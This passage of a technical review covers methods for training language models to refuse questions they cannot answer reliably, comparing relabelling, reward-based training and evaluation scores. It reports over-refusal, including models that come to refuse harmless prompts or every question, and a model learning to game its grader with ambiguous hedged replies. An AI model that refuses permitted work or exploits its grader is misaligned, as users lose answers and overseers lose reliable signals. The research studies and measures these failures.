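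Most repeated errors also don't seem to be popular misconceptions, which different models would probably share. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one, though the overlap is probably low partly because the larger model knew many of the answers. Tan and colleagues don't settle what causes the repeated errors. In experiments with synthetic data, Xu and colleagues produced more high-belief errors by making false information more common and more consistent in the training text, so models can at least learn such errors from their training data.

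A better test of belief is whether the answer holds up when the question changes. A model that believes Chicago hosted the 1904 Games should also include Chicago when asked which American cities have held the Olympics. Xu and colleagues used a simpler test, asking models to reconsider their answers. The models tended to reaffirm high-belief errors. Even after training to reject incorrect answers, they refused the questions behind these errors less often than other questions they got wrong. Relabelling may therefore leave many confident errors in place, which makes the charge of dishonesty less serious but means users still get wrong answers.

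### Wrong answers from models that know

The assumption that models don't give wrong answers when they know the right one also has exceptions. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, and asked them again with differently worded prompts that contained no tricks. Some of the answers were wrong, and in 9–43% of cases the model was also highly certain of its wrong answer.

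To check that the knowledge was there, Simhi and colleagues used *steering*, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's hidden state while it runs. Steering towards correct answers removed up to 22% of errors on questions the model had shown it could answer, but less than 8% of errors on questions it never got right.

Some knowledge never appears in the samples. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who someone married or which label released a record. On 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. They then added the correct answer to the list and used a probe to score all the candidates from the model's hidden states. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

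That is about one in six of the questions with no correct sample, all of which would receive a refusal under the most lenient cut-off. For these questions, "I don't know" accurately describes what the model can say but not what it has stored. Luck may account for part of the figure, since the correct answer is more likely to rank first by chance when a question has few distinct wrong answers. The amount of hidden knowledge also varied between models. The probe's measure of knowledge exceeded the best measure based on output probabilities by 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

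### How models recognise what they don't know

Research on models' internals gives some support to the idea that refusals reflect a real internal state. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) studied Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many features, few of which are active at once. They asked the model about players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

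Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four entity types. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened an unknown-entity feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused nearly every question. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. They had found the features in the version of Gemma without chat training, so fine-tuning seems to have connected refusal to a signal that already existed. Strengthening the feature required adding a vector about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

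Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuses by default unless "known entity" features suppress the refusal. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates these features, but a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, does not. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model said he played chess. The model can also invent an answer without this intervention if it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

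In both cases the signal is about the entity, but the user is asking about a particular fact. The model may answer a question about the 1904 Olympics because the event is familiar, even if it can't recall the host, and may refuse one about an obscure musician even if it knows which label released their record. Such a refusal reflects a real internal state, but that state isn't specific enough to show whether the model knows the answer.

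### A shared mechanism for two kinds of refusal

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares "I don't know" with refusals of dangerous requests. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts: an unanswerable prompt, an answerable counterpart, an unsafe prompt and a harmless counterpart. For each kind of refusal, they measured the average difference in hidden state between the refused prompts and their counterparts. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 across six models.

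A classifier trained to separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones also separated unanswerable prompts from answerable ones with 80–86% accuracy, but a classifier trained on the unanswerable prompts reached only 58–63% on the unsafe ones. The two kinds of refusal differed markedly only in the last layers, where refusals of unanswerable prompts favoured words such as "presently" and refusals of unsafe prompts favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers conclude that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it.

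If so, the stated reason may not be what triggered the refusal. In one example, steering along the knowledge-specific direction made a refusal sound more like a lack of information, and steering along the safety-specific direction made it sound more like a matter of policy. However, the unanswerable prompts named invented or unverifiable things, and the researchers kept only those that all six models refused, so the mechanism could differ for a real fact that a model fails to recall.

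The training experiments also suggest that refusal can spread beyond cases of missing knowledge. The researchers used CRaFT to teach knowledge refusals and a separate dataset to teach safety refusals, in both orders. These are the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column covers harmless prompts from XSTest, a test for exaggerated safety refusals.

| Training | Right, TriviaQA | Wrong, TriviaQA | Refused, TriviaQA | Refused, harmless prompts |
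|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge only | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% | 59.6% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2% | 8.3% | 49.5% | 74.8% |

Knowledge training alone more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless prompts, which were not chosen to test gaps in its knowledge. Refusals also rose for Qwen, from 35% to 55%, but fell for Gemma, from 83% to 69%. Llama had apparently learned, in part, to refuse more in general. Later safety training corrected much of this, probably because its data also discouraged needless refusals.

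### Own knowledge or surface cues

A model could refuse the right questions without drawing on its own knowledge, because rare names and specialist topics predict errors for almost any model. Yang and colleagues argue that their results on new question sets rule out a shortcut based on TriviaQA. The results do make a shortcut specific to that dataset unlikely. But questions about rare names are hard in every dataset, so a model that refused them would also do well on new question sets.

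Some refusals, such as those that disappeared when researchers removed one instruction from the prompt, clearly follow surface cues. The R-Tuning model that marked nearly every NEC question as unsure, answerable or not, was probably reacting to the type of question. Spelling may matter as well. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity feature was active for "Michael Joordan", though a person would still recognise the name. It was also active for the film title "20 Angry Men", where doubt is justified.

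There is also evidence that refusals depend on something specific to the model. Kang and colleagues found that refusals tracked familiarity only when the refusals in the training data did. Cheng and colleagues' model did worse when trained on labels from other models, though those labels also contained more refusals. When Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were active more often, as expected. But the songs were new to every model, and known entities are probably more famous than unknown ones, so neither the song test nor the comparison of known and unknown entities separates what a particular model knows from how rare the entity is in general.

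A sharper test would use questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. The small overlap in repeated errors suggests that there are many such questions. If refusals depend on topic or rarity, the two models should refuse mostly the same questions after training on their relabelled answers. If refusals depend on what each model knows, each should refuse the questions it used to get wrong, even when the subjects are equally obscure.

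### More accurate wording

The simplest improvement is to change the refusal to "I can't answer this reliably". Expected accuracy measures reliability, so this wording matches what the builders tested. It leaves open what the model has stored, and it is true of a model that answers "Chicago" every time.

A tentative answer tells the user more. For the Olympics question, the replies could look like this:

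| Ten samples | Possible target under relabelling | More accurate reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago ten times | "I don't know" | "Chicago, I think, but please check" |
| St. Louis twice, eight other cities once each | "St. Louis" | "I'm not sure. My best guess is St. Louis" |
| St. Louis nine times, Chicago once | "This is beyond my knowledge" | "St. Louis, I'm fairly sure" |
| Ten different cities | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

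Without this training, a model's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to whether its answer is right. When Xu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to state its confidence in its TriviaQA answers, 62–69% of its wrong answers received higher confidence than the average for its right answers. For Mistral 7B, the figure was about 92%.

The confidence has to come from the model's record. Builders could group separate test questions by how much the model's sampled answers agree, measure the accuracy of each group, and use that figure as the stated confidence for training questions with the same level of agreement. If unanimous answers are right 90% of the time, "London" and "Chicago" would both be labelled "about 90% sure". The target would then depend on the model's state and track record rather than on whether this particular answer was right. To avoid reinforcing "Chicago", builders can compute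 the training loss only on the statement of confidence.

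## Using rewards instead of fixed labels

Each of these recipes fixes the training targets before training starts. In reinforcement learning, a grader instead scores the answers the model gives during training, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader still needs the gold answer, but the model never has to copy it.

### From a score to an update

Most recent work uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each question, the current model produces a group of answers, usually eight or sixteen. An answer with reward r gets the *advantage*

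A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

A common reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model answers the 1904 Olympics question eight times, refusing once and naming a wrong city seven times. The mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The refusal's advantage is therefore about +2.65, and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. Other groups of eight give different results:

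| Right | Refusals | Wrong | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a refusal | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | +1.60 | +0.44 | −0.73 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | +0.38 | −2.65 | – |

A refusal is reinforced when the group has more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the break-even accuracy of one half that Pan and colleagues derive for this reward. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from them. A model that always says "Chicago" would therefore keep saying it, whereas relabelling would give it a refusal to train on.

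*Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used the fixed-reward scheme as a baseline for a small Llama 2 model before the scheme became popular. The paper's own method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), trained a scoring model on pairs of replies and used its scores as the reward. The pairs resembled those of Cheng and colleagues, except that a refusal ranked above a wrong answer only if every sampled answer was wrong. On arithmetic problems, RLKF got 31.9% right and 11.9% wrong, while the fixed rewards got 27.6% right and 32.4% wrong.

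Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model directly on the preferred replies to the arithmetic problems. This version got 52.4% of the arithmetic right, but it refused about 80% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. RLKF refused about 43% of them, although its training included some GSM8K questions.

### TruthRL and the relabelled baseline

Wei and colleagues combine the +1, 0, −1 reward with GRPO in their method, TruthRL. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions supplied with web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives percentages averaged over the four sets, with and without documents to consult, and refusals make up the rest.

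| Method | Right, Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong, Llama 3.1 8B | Right, Llama with documents | Wrong, Llama with documents | Right, Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong, Qwen2.5 7B | Right, Qwen with documents | Wrong, Qwen with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows refusal | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| Fine-tuning on gold answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 40.9 | 59.1 |
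| Relabelling | 19.9 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 37.7 | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning | 31.7 | 56.8 | 37.7 | 53.5 | 23.8 | 48.4 | 41.1 | 30.2 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 37.6 | 14.6 |

Wei and colleagues' relabelled baseline uses their 256-sample rule, with gold answers as the targets for known questions. They call it "R-Tuning", but the original R-Tuning kept the gold answer even for unknown questions, so the baseline's figures are weak evidence about the original method.

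The relabelled baseline implies almost no penalty for a wrong answer, but this cannot explain all of TruthRL's advantage. With Llama, TruthRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it was better whatever the penalty. With Qwen and no documents, the two models gave similar numbers of wrong answers, but TruthRL gave nearly twice as many right ones. With documents, they gave the same number of right answers, but TruthRL's rate of wrong answers was 21 points lower.

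Some of the gap probably comes from the form of the targets. The prompt asked the models to reason step by step before answering, while the relabelled baseline trained on bare gold answers and refusals. The results on GSM8K, which was not part of the training data, suggest how much this matters:

| Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows refusal | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
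| Fine-tuning on gold answers | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0% |
| Relabelling | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

Fine-tuning on gold answers alone cut accuracy from 83% to 16%, probably because the model stopped reasoning before it answered. Refusing maths problems is reasonable at that accuracy, so the relabelled model's over-refusal is less severe than it looks, even though it refused nearly everything.

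Fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning mostly avoided the damage. In that baseline, each target was a sampled chain of reasoning that ended in a right answer, or in "I don't know" if all 256 samples had failed. It is the fairer comparison for TruthRL, but it has the same lenient rule for refusals. Wei and colleagues did not train a model on its own reasoning with a cut-off of one half, which would be a closer comparison because that cut-off matches TruthRL's reward.

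There is also direct evidence that TruthRL refuses the questions it should. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it refused 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the baselines mostly gave wrong answers. On questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", it raised right answers from about 50% to 69% and lowered wrong ones from 40% to 17%. The gains were smaller for a stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B. When that model was given documents, its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, and its right answers stayed at about 51%.

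### Changing the value of a refusal

The reward for refusing sets the cut-off between answering and refusing. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three values of this reward and tested each model on CRAG with documents provided. The second column is calculated from the rewards.

| Reward for refusing | Answering pays above an accuracy of | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
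| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that zero is the best value, but their score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which counts the harm of a wrong answer as equal to the benefit of a right one. If the harm is more than about 1.7 times the benefit, +0.5 is better. A value of −0.5 is hard to justify, since it is better only if the harm is less than 0.15 times the benefit.

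Another variant brought fixed labels back into the reward. On questions where all 256 original samples had failed, a refusal earned +1 and any other reply −1. With documents, this barely changed the average share of wrong answers but lowered the share of right answers from 44.4% to about 42%. Wei and colleagues attribute this to labels that went out of date as the model learned.

Their experiments with DPO also suggest that fresh samples help. They trained on preference pairs built from the model's answers, then repeated the process with new samples. Wrong answers fell from 51.1% after the initial DPO training to 31.7% after three further rounds, but rose to 42.8% after a fourth. TruthRL, which samples throughout training, reduced wrong answers to 18.8%. The incentives also differed, because the DPO pairs favoured a refusal only when all 256 samples had failed.

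### When the model refuses everything

The same reward can also teach a model to stop answering. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. Refusals rose quickly and right answers fell. In the worst case, with 64 questions per update, the model refused every question. Every answer in a group then had the same reward, so the model could learn nothing more.

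They trace the collapse to groups that contain only refusals and wrong answers. Early in training, these were the most common groups that affected how often the model refused, and refusals always get a positive advantage in them. A smaller penalty for wrong answers doesn't help, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the reduction. With one refusal and seven wrong answers, the refusal's advantage is +2.65 whether a wrong answer loses one point or a tenth of a point.

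Refusing made sense at that stage because the model began with only 38.7% of the questions right, so its answers lost points on average. But when Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers, the same model reached 56.3%, although it stopped refusing altogether. The +1, 0, −1 reward can therefore push a model to refuse before it learns to answer more questions correctly.

KARL changes both the reward and the order of training. Its main reward depends on the group of eight:

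- If at least one answer is right, right answers earn +1, and refusals and wrong answers earn −1.
- If none is right, refusals earn +1 and wrong answers −1.

In the first stage, half of the questions use this reward. The other half use a simpler one that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups containing only refusals and wrong answers have no effect on training. In the second stage, which starts halfway through training, every question uses the main reward.

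The table compares the methods on Natural Questions and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions not used in training. All figures are percentages, and refusals make up the rest.

| Method | Right, Llama, Natural Questions | Wrong, Llama, Natural Questions | Right, Llama, ARC | Wrong, Llama, ARC | Right, Qwen, Natural Questions | Wrong, Qwen, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
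| Prompt that allows refusal | 38.7 | 55.3 | 81.7 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 44.5 |
| Relabelling | 24.8 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 82.4 | 17.6 | 37.0 | 63.0 |
| +1, 0, −1 reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 71.9 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 80.0 | 10.9 | 26.3 | 24.2 |

The Llama model trained on relabelled answers refused 88% of the ARC questions. It seems to have learned to refuse from the training questions and carried this over to an unrelated test. A loss of reasoning ability is unlikely to be the cause, because the model fine-tuned only on gold answers still got 77.6% right.

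Whether KARL improves on the +1, 0, −1 reward depends on how much harm wrong answers do. On Natural Questions, KARL is better for Llama if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen, the threshold is 0.75. If the harm and good are equal, the Qwen model that refused 83% of the questions scores higher than KARL. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first by a summary score that gives zero to a model that refuses every question, and more than zero to one that always answers and is right 5% of the time.

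Other experiments show how easily a model can lose the ability to refuse. When the first stage rewarded only right answers throughout, refusals disappeared and never came back, because the second stage had none to reinforce. Training on questions that Llama already got right about 90% of the time had nearly the same effect, and the final model refused 0.5% of Natural Questions and got 51% wrong. Training on questions that Llama got right only about 10% of the time worked almost as well as the standard mix.

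### TIAR and REIN

Pan and colleagues' TIAR keeps the +1, 0, −1 reward but adjusts the advantage of each refusal. It adds 1 − 2p, where p is the share of right answers among the group's attempts, excluding refusals. In the group with one refusal and seven wrong answers, this raises the refusal's advantage from 2.65 to 3.65. With one refusal, two right answers and five wrong ones, the advantage rises from 0.44 to 0.87.

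They adjust the advantage because changing the reward itself would also change the advantages of the other answers. A higher reward for refusing raises the group mean, which would lower the advantage of each right answer in the second group from 1.60 to 1.48. When they tried changing the reward, average accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

TIAR leaves the break-even accuracy at one half. Its adjustment to the reward for refusing is positive when most attempts are wrong and negative when most are right, so it only strengthens the existing incentive to refuse in the first case and to answer in the second. It also raises the reward for refusing in the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse.

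The measured gains are small. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions that have no good answer, TIAR had a higher F1 score than the plain reward on 17 of 31 datasets. F1 combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. This result could easily be due to chance, because Pan and colleagues trained each model only once and the small model that graded the test replies matches human judgments only about 82% of the time.

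Relabelling does better on the same tests than on those of Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues. Pan and colleagues report results on one dataset from each of six categories. Qwen3-8B trained on relabelled answers had the best or joint-best F1 on three of them, although Llama trained the same way had the worst on five. Many of these questions contain a false premise or leave out necessary information, so a model can refuse them without knowing the limits of its own knowledge.

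In REIN, the model reviews its draft before it answers or refuses, and Huang and colleagues reward it for judging the draft correctly. A refusal also gets a separate reward of +1 if none of the group's sixteen final answers is right and −1 if any is. They begin with brief supervised fine-tuning to teach the model the format, and at first they include a statement in the prompts that it may refuse.

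For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the refusal reward did most of the work:

| Rewards used | Right | Wrong | Refused or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 84.6% | 15.2% | 0.2% |
| With reflection | 85.2% | 14.8% | 0% |
| With refusal | 84.3% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| With both | 85.0% | 8.8% | 6.2% |

The paper's headline figure is a 58–72% reduction in a "hallucination proxy", which measures how often the model endorses a wrong draft. The reflection reward does reduce this, but the share of wrong final answers fell less.

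Across four maths and reasoning tests, Qwen averaged about 72% right and 19% wrong with REIN, 67% and 23% with the TruthRL reward, and 62% and 24% with relabelling, but the relabelled model got the most questions right on ARC-Challenge. Huang and colleagues also checked REIN's refusals by drawing 64 samples per question. On GSM8K, 83% of the questions the model refused had no right answer among the 64 samples, and the model refused 71% of all such questions.

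### Which faults rewards remove

Rewards deal well with outdated labels. If the model learns that St. Louis hosted the 1904 Games, its right answers start earning points immediately. Rewards also avoid the problem that Schulman described, since training can reinforce only answers the model has produced. Developers can also see and change the penalty for a wrong answer.

They do not tell developers what the penalty should be. One way to postpone that choice is to reward a stated confidence. Wei and colleagues describe a method called RLCR, in which the model always answers and gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

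y − (c − y)².

If the model is right 30% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09 points on average, while stating 0.9 loses 0.27. The model earns the most by stating its actual chance of being right, and the developer or user can decide later how much confidence is enough.

Grading errors can do more damage with rewards than with relabelling. If the grader accepts one of eight wrong answers, that answer's advantage is +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. In KARL and REIN, the same mistake also makes the question look answerable, so every refusal in the group loses points. If the gold answer is wrong, the error recurs each time the question comes up.

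A model can also learn to exploit the grader. When Gao and colleagues used one language model to sort replies into right, wrong and refused, training produced ambiguous replies such as "It may have been St. Louis, but I don't know", which could count as right if the city was correct and as a refusal if it wasn't. They now search for refusal phrases first and pass only the remaining replies to the grader.

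Small groups also bring back sampling error, and refusals make it worse because they leave fewer attempts at an answer. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 6% of the time. If six of the eight replies are refusals, the other two will both be wrong 49% of the time, and KARL would reward the refusals in those cases. With groups of four instead of eight, KARL's refusal rate on Natural Questions rose from 41% to 57%.

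Nor do rewards make refusals more honest, because the model still learns from a grader's verdicts.

### When fixed labels still make sense

The results favour rewards over relabelling for developers who have the resources and a reliable grader. The advantage is clearest on factual questions, where models trained with rewards often gave more right answers with a similar number of wrong ones.

Relabelling is simpler to run than reinforcement learning. Developers sample once, read the targets, correct bad gold answers and then fine-tune with ordinary tools. They can reuse the same samples to try several cut-offs, whereas changing the penalty in reinforcement learning requires another full training run. Developers who read the targets may also catch a faulty grader before it affects the model.

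The difference in compute between reward training and relabelling depends on the number of samples. Pan and colleagues used 107 GPU-hours to train one model on 656 questions. They ran 20 updates, each with 64 questions and eight answers per question, for a total of about 10,000 sampled replies. Relabelling the same questions takes about 6,600 replies at ten samples per question, but 168,000 at 256. Even so, relabelling needs only one short round of fine-tuning afterwards, and developers can draw all the samples in advance.

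Fixed labels are also useful before reinforcement learning. A model that refuses once in a hundred replies will produce a refusal in only about 8% of groups of eight, so there are few refusals to reward. A small relabelled set can supply the missing refusals, especially for errors that the model repeats every time. A prompt that allows refusal may achieve the same with less effort, but none of TruthRL, KARL, TIAR and REIN compares the two. Developers who start with relabelling should use the model's own reasoning in the targets and keep that stage short, because a model that already refuses most questions is close to the collapse that Gao and colleagues describe.

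## Testing the trained model

If a trained model refuses 30% of its test questions, developers can't tell from that rate alone whether it has learned which questions it can't answer or just refuses more often. They also need to find out how it would have answered the questions it refused, and whether a method that needs fewer resources would have refused the same ones.

### Held-out questions and the four outcomes

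Developers should set the test questions aside before they sample or label anything. They should also remove test questions that ask for a training fact in other words. For example, a model trained on the host of the 1904 Games should not be tested on "Where were the third modern Olympics held?" Developers should choose the cut-off using a separate set of questions, because a cut-off tuned on the test set will look better than it is. With 1,000 test questions, the margin of error on a share of 20% is about 2.5 percentage points. The test should include borderline questions even if the training set did not, because users will ask them.

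The original model answers every question, then the trained model does, and a grader marks each reply as right, wrong or a refusal. Yang and colleagues' prudence and over-conservativeness scores sort the trained model's refusals by whether the original model answered correctly, which shows how many correct answers users have lost. Zhu and colleagues object that the original model's answers may no longer reflect what the trained model can answer. The alternative is to make the trained model answer the questions it refused.

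It is worth checking refusals against both the original model's answers and the answers the trained model gives when forced. Suppose the original model named St. Louis as host of the 1904 Olympics, and the trained model refuses the question but says "Chicago" when forced to answer. The refusal is now justified, but only because the model lost the correct answer during training.

### Making the model answer what it refused

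In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025; not the group behind TIAR) describe a forced-answer pass in detail. They first ask every question with refusal allowed. They then repeat only the refused questions, using a prompt with ten answered examples and an instruction always to give an answer. To check that the prompt's wording didn't change what the models knew, they compared the verdicts on questions a model had answered under both prompts. The verdicts agreed more than 90% of the time.

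Suppose two models are trained from the same original model, which got 60 of 100 questions right. After training, each refuses 30 of the 100. One tends to refuse questions it would get wrong, and the other refuses at random.

| Model | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Refused, right when forced | Refused, wrong when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Random | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 |

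The selective model is 71% accurate on the questions it answers and 33% accurate on those it refuses. The random model is 60% accurate on both, so its refusals are no better than refusing the same share of questions at random.

Relabelled models can be hard to force to answer, because they have trained on thousands of refusals and may repeat one whatever the prompt. Pan and colleagues count a refusal in the second pass as a wrong answer, which is harmless if repeated refusals are rare. But if the random model refused again on half of its 30 questions, 21 of its forced answers would be counted as wrong instead of 12, and its refusals would look better chosen than the selective model's. Developers should report repeated refusals separately. They can also begin the model's reply with "The answer is", or block the token that starts a refusal.

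### The Refusal Index

The gap between the two accuracies changes with how often a model refuses, which makes it awkward for comparing a cautious model with a bold one. Pan and colleagues propose the *Refusal Index* for this purpose. Each question has a probability r that the model refuses it and a probability e that the model gets it wrong when it answers. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between the two:

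RI = corr(rank of r, rank of e).

To compute it directly, developers would rank the questions from least to most likely to be refused, rank them again from least to most likely to be wrong, and correlate the two lists. The result is 1 if the orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to refuse the questions it finds easier. (The paper's notation counts a refusal as an error, which would build in some correlation, but its estimate uses the forced answers.)

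Measuring r and e for every question would take many samples. Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from the two passes instead, using only the four counts in a table like the one above. They assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the pull towards refusing and one for difficulty, which together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. The model refuses when the first score passes a threshold and errs when the second passes another. The refusal rate and the error rate fix the two thresholds. That leaves one unknown, the correlation ρ between the scores, and a program finds the value that best reproduces the four counts. A standard formula converts it to a rank correlation:

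RI = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

For the selective model, ρ is about 0.55 and the index is about 0.53, while both are zero for the random model. If the random model refused again on half of its questions and the developers counted those refusals as wrong, its index would be about 0.43.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA. The table shows six of them, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two shares.

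| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 6% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 5% | 93% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5% | 21% | 74% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16% | 34% | 50% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 60% | 6% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 51% | 41% | 0.12 |

No model's index came close to 1. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, and size did not predict it. The strongest predictor was the company that made the model, though three of the eight companies had only one model in the test and none had more than four. A high index does not make a model useful, since Claude 3.5 Haiku tied for first place while answering 2% of the questions correctly.

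Pan and colleagues also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged refusal. The index changed much less than the other scores, typically varying by 9% of its average, compared with 22% for SimpleQA's F-score. It varied most for Gemma 3 12B, at 23%. The paper's confidence interval for that model, −0.07 to 0.19, excludes its score of 0.25, so the Gemma figure is doubtful. The index also needs about a quarter more questions than simpler scores to be equally stable, and 100 questions would be far too few.

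### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues wanted a single number that rewards both right answers and well-chosen refusals. They plot the share of right answers against the share of wrong ones, and draw a line from zero through the original model's position. A model that refuses at random slides down this line towards zero, losing right and wrong answers in proportion. The *Truthful Helpfulness Score* measures how far the trained model lies on the better side of the line. It works out to

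THS = right − wrong × (original right / original wrong).

In the example, the original model got 60 right and 40 wrong, so each wrong answer loses 1.5 points. The selective model scores 50 − 20 × 1.5 = 20, and the random model scores 42 − 28 × 1.5 = 0. The original model and a model that refuses everything also score 0.

Zhu and colleagues invented two models to show why they needed a new score. Each was trained from an original that got half of 100 questions right. The first gets 30 right and 20 wrong, and the second gets 30 right and 15 wrong. The second is plainly better to use, and its Truthful Helpfulness Score is higher, at 15 against 10. Yang and colleagues' honesty score puts the first slightly ahead, at 80% to 79.4%, because the second refuses more of the questions that the original got right. The second still gets 30 right because it has learned new answers, but these do not raise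 its honesty score. The honesty score therefore measures reasonably well what happened to the old answers, but it is a poor guide to which model to release.

The new score also contains a hidden penalty for wrong answers, which depends on the original model's accuracy. If the original model answered everything, answering a question raises the score only if the trained model's chance of being right is above the original's average accuracy. If the original was 90% accurate, a wrong answer loses nine points for each point a right answer gains, so the trained model would do better to refuse a question it gets right 85% of the time. If the original was 20% accurate, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. For the same Llama 3 model, the penalty is 2.0 on TriviaQA and 0.7 on Natural Questions, although errors are equally harmful on both. Scores for different models or question sets are therefore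 hard to compare.

New knowledge also raises the score. Ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU raised Llama 3's accuracy from 66.8% to 69.5%, which gave it a score of 8 even though it refused no questions. The next table adds a third invented model, trained from the same original as the other two. It keeps the original's 60 right answers, learns 20 more, and then refuses 30% of all questions at random.

| Measure | Selective | Random | Random, with more knowledge |
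|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Right | 50% | 42% | 56% |
| Wrong | 20% | 28% | 14% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 71% | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy on refused questions, when forced | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| Honesty score | 67% | 50% | 58% |
| Truthful Helpfulness Score | 20 | 0 | 35 |
| Refusal Index | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

Every measure except the refusal rate distinguishes the first two models. Only the Refusal Index and the comparison of accuracy on answered and refused questions show that the third model refuses questions regardless of whether it knows the answer. A user should still prefer the third model, because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The index is useful for checking whether relabelling taught the model anything about its own knowledge. Developers deciding which model to release should count right answers and subtract a penalty of their choice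 for each wrong one.

### Comparison with simpler methods

The easiest baseline to run is the original model with a prompt that allows it to refuse. Every test should include it, because training can do worse than the prompt on a new set of questions. Zhu and colleagues found this with Llama 3. Training helped on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, where the prompt had a Truthful Helpfulness Score of 12.0, compared with 18.8 for training on labels based on accuracy alone and 21.5 for CRaFT. On Natural Questions, the prompt scored 5.0, accuracy labels −0.1 and CRaFT 0.4.

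The second baseline applies the idea behind relabelling without training. Developers sample ten answers from the original model and use the most common one, or a refusal if that answer's share falls below a threshold. The 1904 question produced "Chicago" five times, so a threshold of 0.6 gives a refusal. Developers should choose the threshold on separate questions so that this method refuses as often as the trained model, then count right and wrong answers for both.

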